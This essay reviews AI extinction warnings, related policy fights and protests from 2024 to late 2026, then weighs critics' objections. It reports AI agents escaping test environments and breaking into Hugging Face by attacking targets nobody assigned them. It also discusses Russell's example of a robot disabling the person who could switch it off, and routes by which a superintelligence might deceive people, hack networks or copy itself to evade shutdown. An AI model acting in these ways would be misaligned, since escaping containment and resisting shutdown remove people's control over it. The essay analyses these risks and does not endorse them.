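In 2024 campaigners turned the warning into draft rules, which gave opponents specific proposals to attack. One group proposed a 20-year pause. Several wanted to restrict any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, and Weiss-Blatt shows that some chose this limit badly. The Center for AI Safety had suggested banning the open release of models trained with more than 10^23 operations, which would have covered Llama 2, a Meta model that now looks harmless. The criticism is fair, because when models pass a supposed danger threshold without incident, people have reason to doubt the next threshold proposed by the same group.

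Her other example from that year, the EU's AI Act, is much weaker. Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting, came to think the Act was too broad and left companies unsure of their legal position. Weiss-Blatt counts this as a regret caused by doom-mongering. But the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and most of it concerns uses such as hiring, credit and policing. The campaigners had much influence only on the late additions about general-purpose models.

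The main fight was over SB 1047, a California bill that Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 with support from the Center for AI Safety. The final version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state could have sued them if a model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, along with many start-ups, academics and several Democrats in Congress. After securing amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

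The legislature passed the bill and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. He objected that it singled out models by their cost and size, when a smaller model in a sensitive setting might be just as dangerous, but he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. These stated reasons do not fit well with Weiss-Blatt's reading of the veto as proof that politicians who listen to doomsayers come to regret it. A year after the veto, Newsom signed a milder law on transparency. In September 2026 he signed an order to speed up a state law calling for independent oversight of AI companies (Cappelletti 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Associated Press).

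Still, Weiss-Blatt reasonably thought at the end of 2024 that the alarm had peaked. Donald Trump had won the presidency and was choosing advisers who wanted fewer rules. He revoked Joe Biden's order on AI safety when he took office in January 2025, and in February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety".

### 2025: a scenario, a book and a proposed ban

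In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, published *AI 2027* with Scott Alexander and three others. It describes, month by month, how a fictional American company automates its own research, falls into a race with China, and ends up with systems that nobody understands. *AI 2027* has two endings. In one the AI kills nearly everyone by about 2030, and in the other the company slows down in time and a handful of people are left with enormous power. The argument was largely Good and Bostrom's, but *AI 2027* added dates and a geopolitical plot that people in Washington recognised. Vance said in an interview that he had read it.

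The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, followed in September and became a bestseller. In a post of the same name for the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's username) and Sabien (2026) list admirers ranging from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon and recall that Representative Brad Sherman held the book up in Congress. They are describing their own success, so they naturally dwell on the admirers, but the range is striking for a subject that had been confined to a few web forums.

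In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Prince Harry, Bannon, Richard Branson, Wozniak, Hinton and Bengio signed the statement. Two and a half years earlier, the institute had asked for a six-month pause on training any system more powerful than GPT-4. The proposed ban had no end date, but it was narrower because it applied only to systems that did not yet exist.

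### July 2026: a letter from inside the companies

By the summer of 2026 the leading AI companies were well on the way to automating their own research, and their staff began to say in public that this frightened them. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement by employees of these companies, had 1,134 signatures when Stan (2026) reported on it on 28 July in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and 1,171 later. The signatories included Amodei and several of his co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior people at Google. Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI in protest in 2024, signed as an employee of Anthropic.

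The signatories wrote that AI might soon improve faster than anyone could understand or control it, and that no company or country would slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for slowing the whole field. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN report published by ABC13, presents them as urging the government to slow AI down, but they asked only for the means to do so. Their statement does not mention extinction, though some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI called the race deadly and wrote that people must coordinate to slow it "to survive".

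CNN linked the letter to the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had disclosed the week before. The letter itself cites the automation of AI research as its reason and never mentions the break-in. OpenAI replied that it agreed with possibly pacing development, Anthropic said it was glad of the broad agreement, and Meta declined to comment.

### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had trained models for three years, nearly all of that time at OpenAI and the rest at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports his most quoted claim, that the people who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added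 that executives softened this for the press and admitted their fear in private.

Coxon was mainly reporting what his colleagues thought, and some of them confirmed it that night. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Some commentators confused Hubinger's decade, which runs to 2036, with Coxon's, which ends in about four years, and wrote of a 10 percent chance of extinction by 2030. The replies are good evidence that people at Anthropic hold this belief, but much weaker evidence that it is true, since none of the three gave new facts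 about what the models could do.

Many readers suspected a publicity stunt. Coxon told reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares vested and had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. That rules out a financial motive in his case, but it doesn't answer the wider argument that such warnings serve the companies.

Politicians in both American parties responded within two days. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, on a "blind race to build a death machine first". Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican and one of the most vocal advocates of beating China to advanced AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and accepted that guardrails were needed. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and that month the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence.

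On 10 September reporters asked Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction, and he replied, in Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026), "No, I don't have any." His concern was losing to China. Four days later he called the idea a hoax, like the investigation into his campaign's ties with Russia, and said that the only guardrail America needed was a strong and smart president. Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026), a Reuters report, records him asking why AI firms wanted regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Other critics say the firms want the rules because they expect to profit from them. Trump gave a reason to develop AI quickly but no argument that the danger was unreal, and winning the race would be little comfort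 if the winner could not control what it had built.

China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned the day before Trump's posts about foreign powers using AI to threaten social order, and he named Anthropic's Claude Mythos for its hacking ability. Although his concern was misuse by rivals, Reuters listed his warning among the signs of growing global alarm about extinction, along with a planned UN Security Council meeting and a gathering of AI executives that King Charles was to host in Scotland.

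Amodei had published his essay on 12 September, between Trump's two statements. He argued that models should improve more slowly because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", attacking targets that nobody had assigned to them. He worried that in six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek a deal with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators.

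The next day Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the pseudonymous blogger paddo (2026) compared the two men's texts and found that they agreed on the danger but differed on the remedy. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on making models more capable. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

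Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted much stricter limits than either man. The bill they unveiled on 23 September would ban building superintelligence and halt work on other advanced AI until a new federal department had written rules for it. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, and one said that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

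Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence very broadly, including any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Most writers on the subject reserve the word for AI far beyond human ability in nearly everything. A prosecutor could argue that models already on sale in September 2026 met the bill's definition, and that its permanent ban therefore applied to products that millions of people use at work. A second part of the definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is much closer to what worries the researchers.

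### Why Coxon's post spread

People had resigned from AI companies over safety before, some of them far more senior than Coxon, but his post reached a much larger audience.

| Who resigned | What the post warned of | Reported views on X |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million |
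| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | AI companies are "gambling with our lives" | 115 million in a day, 169 million by 13 September |

The figures for Leike and Sharma come from Lichtenberg, and those for Coxon come from Axios and paddo. X counts each time a post appears on a screen, so 169 million views means far fewer than 169 million people, and a view doesn't show that someone believed the post. The gap between the figures is still too wide to be explained by how views are counted.

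Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's, and paddo also doubts that the message made the difference. Both dismiss the wording too quickly. Leike complained about a company's priorities. Sharma, as American Bazaar reported, wrote that the peril came "not just from AI, or bioweapons" but from a series of connected crises. But Coxon told readers that the people building AI thought it might kill them within about four years. Blunt wording alone was not enough. Yudkowsky had used blunter words since 2023, but he had never worked at the companies he was accusing.

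In paddo's view, the replies mattered most. When Leike and Sharma left, their colleagues said little in public. This time the head of alignment science agreed and gave a number, which turned a resignation into a disclosure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called it a preference cascade, in which people who have kept a belief to themselves voice it once they see others doing so. The reaction of at least one hostile reader fits this account. Newport writes in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that such resignations were nothing new and that the colleagues' agreement shocked him more. The timing also fits, since Hubinger and Marks replied on the first night.

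But colleagues may have answered because the post was already spreading, and each answer would then have spread it further. The July letter is harder for paddo to explain. It had more than 1,100 signatories, including a chief executive and several chief scientists, which was far more corroboration than Coxon received, yet the public response was much smaller. Agreement among insiders seems to have mattered only when it was attached to an alarming sentence.

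Hubinger, Marks and Joe Benton, a third colleague who called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", worked for the same company and belonged to a community whose members often form their opinions together. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers would be.

A publicity campaign may also explain the thread's reach. Eighteen minutes before Coxon's first post, by paddo's account, The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting him, and several people who write about AI policy shared the thread within a quarter of an hour. The philosopher Émile Torres, a long-standing critic of longtermism, thinks the reach came from what appears to have been a coordinated effort. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, credits it with taking existential risk "officially" into the mainstream. An arrangement with a newspaper could well explain the fast first hour,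 but it explains less about the following days, because campaigners had also promoted earlier warnings, with much smaller results.

The summer's security incidents gave people a concrete picture of what losing control might look like. PBS recalled in its report on Coxon that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had got out of test environments and into real computer systems. Amodei names the Hugging Face break-in as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down, which is direct testimony that it changed one person's mind. Axios found that the break-in had already rattled Washington. It is harder to say whether it also influenced the millions who saw Coxon's post. Unlike Leike and Sharma, Coxon wrote after the incidents.

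Lichtenberg's preferred explanation for the difference is anger at data centres. The public already resented AI companies over electricity bills, so it was ready to hear worse about them. Data centres were not a political issue when Hinton left Google. By September 2026, polls showed that most Americans opposed having one near their home. Local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of that year, and the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had once welcomed the industry, had moved to restrict it.

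Sharma's post fits this theory poorly. Lichtenberg himself dates it to almost exactly when opinion on data centres turned, yet it drew about a sixth of the views that Leike's had drawn in 2024, when hardly anyone was protesting about data centres. The wording may explain the difference, but it may also explain a good part of Coxon's success. Testing the theory would require finding out whether people angry about data centres were more likely than others to share the post.

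Between February and September 2026 the models improved, agents escaped from tests, data centres became unpopular and a thousand employees signed a letter. Any of these might have made the audience more receptive, but the dates alone cannot show which did, because we cannot observe how September would have gone without one of them. Dates are more useful for ruling causes out. Lichtenberg lists Sanders's work on a bill to pause AI among the responses to Coxon, but Sanders had already proposed both a ban on superintelligence and a moratorium on data centres. He and Casar would probably have written much the same bill if Coxon had kept his job, though Coxon's post may have won them attention and endorsements.

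Lichtenberg also suggests that the post spread through an availability cascade, a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein for a belief that spreads because people keep repeating it. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily it comes to mind, so each repetition makes the belief seem more plausible and leads more people to repeat it. In a related process, the information cascade, people see that many others have endorsed a claim and reasonably conclude that the crowd knows more than they do. They then endorse it too, without contributing any new knowledge. Either process can start with something as trivial as which accounts happened to share a post first, so one warning may spread widely while a nearly identical one goes unnoticed.

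A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so calling the episode a cascade is no reason to think Coxon wrong, nor do his 169 million views make him more credible than Hinton. The theory fits almost any sudden success and does not explain why Coxon's post spread widely when Sharma's had not. It probably describes how the alarm grew after the first day better than how it began. It also implies that much of the agreement was shallow, which researchers could check by asking the same respondents again some months later, once the posts had stopped.

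### Small crowds, a lawsuit and an election

Far fewer people joined street protests. In March 2026, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people marched on Anthropic's San Francisco office with a group called Stop the AI Race, according to Transformer. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen people on 17 September, nine days after Coxon's post.

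In April police arrested a 20-year-old, Daniel Moreno-Gama, over a petrol bomb thrown at Altman's home. He had written online about existential risk and had posted 34 messages over about two years on a public forum run by PauseAI, a campaign group. PauseAI condemned the attack, but many people outside the AI world cheered it on social media. The tech journalist Brian Merchant thought their resentment had more to do with unaccountable billionaires than with AI safety.

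Campaigners disagree about how to turn that resentment into a movement. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that talk of extinction would not bring hundreds of people to a protest, and that the important marches would be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. The commentator Anton Leicht feared that a coalition built on those grievances would eventually drop existential risk.

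Organisers tried McCoy's approach in the autumn. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists a nurses' union, the Sunrise Movement, which campaigns on climate, and the Women's March among the partners for a national walkout on 20 October, and uses Hubinger's estimate to recruit people. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) describes protesters asking Congress for more thoughtful rules as well as a freeze. On 5 December Extinction Rebellion, a climate group, helped to lead hundreds of people through London behind giant heads of Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and data centres were among the marchers' main complaints. The largest crowd on record, however, came to a PauseAI rally on 21 November that had a single demand, a moratorium on advanced AI. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, puts attendance at about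 1,000. If that figure is right, McCoy was too pessimistic about what a warning about advanced AI can do by itself, though a protest of 1,000 people is still small.

On 12 November, non-profits including Public Citizen, one of the partners in the walkout, filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models.

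In the midterm elections that month, Democrats won both houses of Congress. The Reuters report carried by Geo News had called data centres a major campaign issue. People can oppose a data centre without fearing extinction, so the result shows little about what voters thought of the warnings. Cappelletti reported that possible 2028 presidential candidates had rushed to publish AI plans in the weeks before the Sanders and Casar bill. The industry had prepared too, and by the spring one pro-AI campaign network, Leading the Future, had reported raising more than $75 million, according to Transformer. Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce their bill in January, and Trump can veto it.

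## Objections from AI ethics and AI science, and the replies

Twenty days after Coxon's posts, Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, complained that worries about safety had "completely hijacked" public discussion of AI, and that this had happened at least once a year since the pause letter of 2023. Researchers in AI ethics had made much the same complaint all along. Computer scientists had objected, among other things, that the danger is too remote to plan for and that machines have no wish to rule anyone. Most of these objections predate the models and break-ins of 2026, which have weakened some of them and had little effect on others.

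### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

The best-known statement of the distraction argument is Nature's editorial of June 2023. Timnit Gebru and Nick Clegg, who was then an executive at Meta, have also made the argument, though they agree on little else.

1. Attention, money and legislators' time are limited.
2. Talk of extinction takes them away from harms AI already does, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy.
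3. Those harms should come first.
4. So people should talk much less about extinction.

The first two premises are empirical and the third is moral, and a person could accept either half without the other.

Swoboda and colleagues test the empirical half of the argument. For each effect that critics attribute to talk of extinction, they ask whether it exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would harm work on present problems. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. Technology executives do dominate policy debates, as tobacco and energy executives did, though those industries usually played risks down. And in the month that Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he signed several bills on deepfakes. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument lacks empirical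 support. One of the paper's seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter and is hardly neutral in the dispute, though this does not invalidate the reasoning.

Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, explains that premise 2 can be false even if premise 1 is true. Headlines about extinction would displace headlines about bias if the public had a fixed amount of attention for AI's effects on society, but they may also persuade people to care about the whole subject, and AI ethics may gain more from that than it loses. Häggström and Swoboda and colleagues both cite the writer Erich Grunewald, who tracked various measures of interest in AI ethics after the open letters of spring 2023 and found that most pointed to a substantial rise. An early experiment on the effect of safety messages pointed the same way. Neither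 result is conclusive. ChatGPT made people curious about everything to do with AI, so interest in ethics might have risen even more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, make a narrower version of the argument that is harder to answer: the two sets of concerns can call for opposite rules. Restricting the open release of models makes sense to stop a rogue system from spreading, but it may also protect monopolies and make models harder for outsiders to inspect. More public attention would not remove that conflict. Swoboda and colleagues concede a similar one, since removing prejudice from training data might do nothing about existential risk.

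Sinha's complaint fairly describes the news in September 2026, but it is little evidence of what other causes lost. At least one campaign seems to have gained. The organisers of October's national walkout, who included a nurses' union and a climate group, used Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction to recruit people. This is only one campaign, but it suggests that warnings about extinction don't always compete with other causes.

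The moral half depends largely on whether the danger is real, which Häggström calls the core issue. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, dismissed existential risk as "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". If she is right, present harms come first, but it is hard to see how they could if Hubinger is right that AI has more than a one in ten chance of killing everyone within a decade. A critic might still say that society owes most to the people it is already treating badly. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) finds this outlook common in AI ethics, whereas safety researchers tend to look for whatever benefits the greatest number, including future generations. But extinction would kill the disadvantaged along with everybody else, so the critic has to add either that extinction is very unlikely or that stopping a present harm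 matters more than preventing a possible one. The second position is respectable, but it does not support Whittaker's dismissal of the risk.

Critics have also ranked the two dangers by how soon they are expected, but newer forecasts have weakened this argument. In 2020 the most respected forecast put world-transforming AI about three decades away. By 2024 many estimates had fallen below ten years, and Häggström proposed that people stop calling the risk "long-term". Bristow and colleagues add that "short-term" is also a poor name for bias and inequality, which will persist for the foreseeable future.

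### Too speculative to plan for

Richards and colleagues, three academics from Montreal and one Google executive, published an essay in the magazine Noema two months after the Statement on AI Risk. They object to the statement's claim that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

1. Governments, funders and researchers can give priority to only a few problems.
2. They should take account of how probable each one is.
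3. Extinction by a rogue superintelligence is extremely unlikely, and planning becomes impractical the further ahead anyone tries to look.
4. So it does not belong beside pandemics and nuclear war.

They do not want research on the subject to stop. To support premise 3, they argue that one species usually drives another to extinction by competing for resources, hunting it or changing its environment, not by being more intelligent. Plants may have caused a mass extinction in the Late Devonian by altering the atmosphere, and many of the species that died out were presumably more intelligent than plants. In their view, AI fits none of the three patterns, because people supply its chips and electricity, it cannot hunt, and people control its effect on the climate. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the more intelligent species always wins, but it is weaker as a forecast, since a machine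 designed by people need not follow the precedents set by plants and predators.

They also criticise reasoning they compare to Pascal's wager, in which an infinitely bad outcome outweighs everything else however unlikely it is. They say nobody lives like that, since governments spend little on deflecting asteroids even though asteroids could wipe us out. They suspect that AI researchers don't accept the wager either, because anyone who did would want to stop all AI research or bomb the data centres.

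That inference about what researchers believe has held up poorly. Yudkowsky had called for something close to it in TIME four months earlier. Hubinger kept working at Anthropic despite his estimate, so people evidently can believe that their industry may kill everyone and still work in it.

An older version of the objection held that superintelligence was centuries away, so worrying about it was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes the reply that a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without first considering what they would breathe. That reply has become stronger as companies have spent more on trying to build superintelligence.

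The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks critics have put the burden of proof on the wrong side. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) replies to Nature's editorial, but its argument also applies to Richards and colleagues. The worse a possible disaster is, he argues, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms tolerate many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one can be fatal. Criminal courts, by contrast, require strong proof because they treat convicting an innocent person as worse than freeing a guilty one.

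Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after NASA overrode engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's managers aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, but its engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the true figure was about one in 100. The explosion killed seven people. For a danger to all eight billion, Price suggests a standard at least as strict as that of commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights. By that standard, a modest case is enough to raise the alarm about AI, but anyone who dismisses it must be almost certain. Price argues that Nature's editors could not have had the expertise to be that certain, and he calls their dismissal "little short of reckless".

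The obvious objection is that if a tiny probability is enough whenever the stakes are high enough, anybody can demand attention by describing a sufficiently terrible disaster. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades his victim to hand over his wallet by promising him an astronomically large reward. Price accepts that the objection is reasonable and that decision makers would have to rely on experts to screen out the cranks. But he says it does not apply to AI, because the probabilities claimed are far from tiny. He cites a 2021 survey of people who already worked on the risk. A critic who distrusts that community's judgement has no reason to accept its figures, so surveys of AI researchers in general would have been better evidence.

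Even if Price is right about the burden of proof, he has shown only that the risk deserves serious study, and Richards and colleagues already accept some research. Whether the risk should rank with nuclear war also depends on how probable it is and what could be done about it. Price also says little about the harm a false alarm could do. That harm is small when an editor decides what to print, but it would be much larger with the Sanders and Casar bill, which would delay whatever good advanced AI might do.

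### Sixty years without an intelligence explosion

El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025) took the argument from lack of evidence furthest. He criticised *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* together because both rely on Good and Bostrom's sequence of self-improvement, superintelligence and lethal goals. He looked for evidence of each step in the record from 2023 to 2025 and found none. No system had kept improving itself without human help, and human researchers had produced all the important new designs. The models' faults, such as flattering users and inventing facts, seemed to him to be ordinary engineering problems. He concluded that after sixty years without evidence, people should lower their estimate of the danger and attend to job losses, bias and the concentration of power in a few companies.

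El Louadi's two charts do not support as much as he claims. One shows progress as a smooth line with no sign of a takeoff, but he calculated that line by applying a standard formula to the growth in computing power, not by plotting measured performance. It would have stayed smooth even if models had started to invent better training methods. The other chart shows yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending on research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. However, gains on any test shrink as scores approach 100 percent.

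The sixty years without an explosion are also weak evidence, because Good expected one to begin only once a machine could design machines better than people can. Until then, both he and El Louadi would predict no explosion.

Events in 2026 have also made part of the record out of date. By September, Dario Amodei was writing that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had assigned them. El Louadi had conceded that data up to 2025 could not rule out later acceleration. Still, no AI has improved itself indefinitely without people, and the summer's incidents killed nobody. El Louadi's worry about concentrated power does not depend on any of this.

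Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, accepts more of the argument but still rejects its conclusion. He expects superintelligence eventually, but says in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) that he has never seen anyone explain carefully how a hostile superintelligence would get from wanting to kill all humans to doing it. He thinks the passage in Yudkowsky and Soares's book that attempts this is weak, and that its admirers know nothing about how wars work. Nothing that happened in 2026 answers his objection. A break-in at a software company shows how agents might gain access to computers, but that is far from killing people on every continent. His objection has less force against the broader definition of existential risk, since an AI could permanently take power from humanity and leave billions of people alive.

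### Machines without ambition

The best-known statement of a more basic objection is *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article by Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador.

1. The drive to dominate is a product of evolution, which gave it to some animals because it helped them to reproduce.
2. Intelligence is only a means of reaching goals and does not create that drive.
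3. AI systems did not evolve, so they will lack the drive unless somebody builds it in.
4. So they will not try to take over.

Zador and LeCun point out that orangutans are highly intelligent but mostly solitary, and that among elephants it is the males who fight for dominance. The people who seek power are rarely the most intelligent, either.

Stuart Russell answered with the example of a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee, in a social media exchange reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Suppose there is some chance, however small, that a person will switch the robot off before it gets the coffee. If the robot leaves the person alone, its chance of success is slightly below 100 percent. If it can press a button that switches off the person instead, success is certain. Since only coffee earns a reward, the robot should press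 the button. The robot has no ambition, hatred or survival instinct, and Russell said the result was simple mathematics.

Zador replied that killing people is rarely the best plan, because they retaliate. He added that an omnipotent robot would have gentler options, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell said that this changed the example, and that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid.

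LeCun instead said he understood the argument but thought it applied only to a world whose engineers could build superintelligence yet were stupid enough to give it foolish goals without safeguards. He argued that designers could add restrictions whenever they noticed bad behaviour, and that a second machine built solely to stop the first would beat it, given similar computing power. He compared building AI without such protections to building cars without brakes. Russell replied that Facebook, LeCun's employer at the time, had by LeCun's own account stopped maximising clicks, so it had evidently given a very powerful system the wrong goal and noticed only afterwards.

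By this point the argument had moved from drives to how much risk was acceptable. Yoshua Bengio, the moderator, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem, whereas Russell would not accept the remaining risk.

The incidents of 2026 make LeCun's defence harder to sustain, partly because of how he explained them. Besides blaming the enclosures, he told Forlini that many AI laboratories do not understand cybersecurity. He meant this to be reassuring, because people can fix bad engineering, but his case in 2019 had assumed that the builders of such machines would be too competent to leave out the safeguards. The agents were doing what they had been asked to do, but this does not help his defence, because the same is true of Russell's robot. Still, the break-in is no evidence that AI systems want power for its own sake, and premise 2 is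 as sound as it was. Noema, which had published Richards and colleagues, took a position close to LeCun's in October. Archer (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, denied that the systems were rebelling but accepted that they posed risks.

According to 박, LeCun also said in Seoul that month that current AI mostly reproduces knowledge people already have, except in mathematics and software development. Software is a large exception, because an AI needs software skills both to break into other computers and to automate AI companies' research.

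Other critics object to talking about AI as a creature. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term has never referred to a coherent technology. It covers protein prediction, chess programs, transcription and chatbots, and it began as a marketing label that helped its inventors win a grant and distance themselves from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics. On this view, a claim that "AI" will kill us has no clear subject. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, likewise rejects treating AI as a separate species and compares it to electricity and the internet. These are useful warnings against loose talk, but believers can restate the claim without the disputed word: software able to make plans and act on them over many steps may do things its operators do not want and cannot stop. The agents that broke into Hugging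 Face were software of that kind.

### Would people have time to stop it?

The scientists' last objection grants, for the sake of argument, that a machine might be both superintelligent and hostile. If a doomsday computer would be dangerous, Steven Pinker argues, "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, formerly head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't simply notice what was happening and turn the computers off. By 2023 he regarded AI as an existential risk, though mainly because of misuse. Swoboda and colleagues combine these remarks with the essay by Richards and colleagues into a single argument.

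1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after several developments: people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the economy and give it access to terrible weapons, and they would have to be unable to shut it down.
2. People can intervene at each of these points.
3. So people can prevent the catastrophe.

The philosophers distinguish between chances to act before a superintelligence exists and chances afterwards, and they have little faith in the later ones. A system much better than people at planning and persuasion could earn money on the markets, hack into military networks and copy itself to many computers before anyone tried to switch it off. This reply comes close to winning by definition, because calling the machine a superintelligence assumes that it succeeds at whatever it tries. Richards and colleagues raise a harder practical objection,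 that AI needs mines, power stations and chip factories, all of which people run. Häggström answers that a machine without robots can use people if it is good enough at deceiving them. That is possible, but deceiving enough people for long enough to run a world economy is much harder than deceiving one person.

Swoboda and colleagues see a better chance in acting beforehand, but that requires people to recognise a dangerous system in time and then agree not to build it. New abilities often surprise developers, and no laboratory joined the pause proposed in 2023. The argument shows at most that people *can* prevent a catastrophe. Most of those who fear one would agree, and the letter proposing the pause was itself an attempt to act beforehand.

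Events in 2026 partly support each side. People noticed when agents escaped from tests, which Schmidt would have expected and a sudden takeover would not have allowed. But no one stopped as a result. The AI company employees who signed the July letter wanted new tools for slowing the field down, presumably because they thought the existing ones were inadequate. Their request weakens premise 2 for the stage when intervention should be easiest. By contrast, AI still depends on human workers about as much as it did in 2023.

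Swoboda and colleagues also discuss a third argument from the popular media, which they call the argument from human frailty. It is that AI does serious damage only when people are careless, greedy or malicious, so society should correct those faults and need not spend much on studying AI takeovers. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued similarly when he called the Hugging Face break-in the responsibility of OpenAI's management. The philosophers think there is a good deal of truth in the argument. But some disasters might result from several pieces of research that are harmless separately and that nobody thought to consider together. If defenders of the argument count that oversight as a human failing, then every technological disaster results from human failing and the argument is trivial. Correcting the relevant failings may also require the research that defenders consider unnecessary,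 since engineers who want to contain an AI have to study how it might get out. Without the claim that such research deserves few resources, the argument becomes a sensible case for regulation.

### More than two camps

It is partly accurate to sort all these people into an ethics camp and a safety camp. Bristow and colleagues identify the likelihood of uncontrollable AI as one of the main points of disagreement. The two groups also come from different disciplines and seldom talk to each other. Feelings were so strong in 2024 that Bristow and colleagues withheld some of their paper's references and named none of the people who had commented on it. Yet members of both groups distrust the companies' commitment to responsible AI, want regulation and support many of the same policies.

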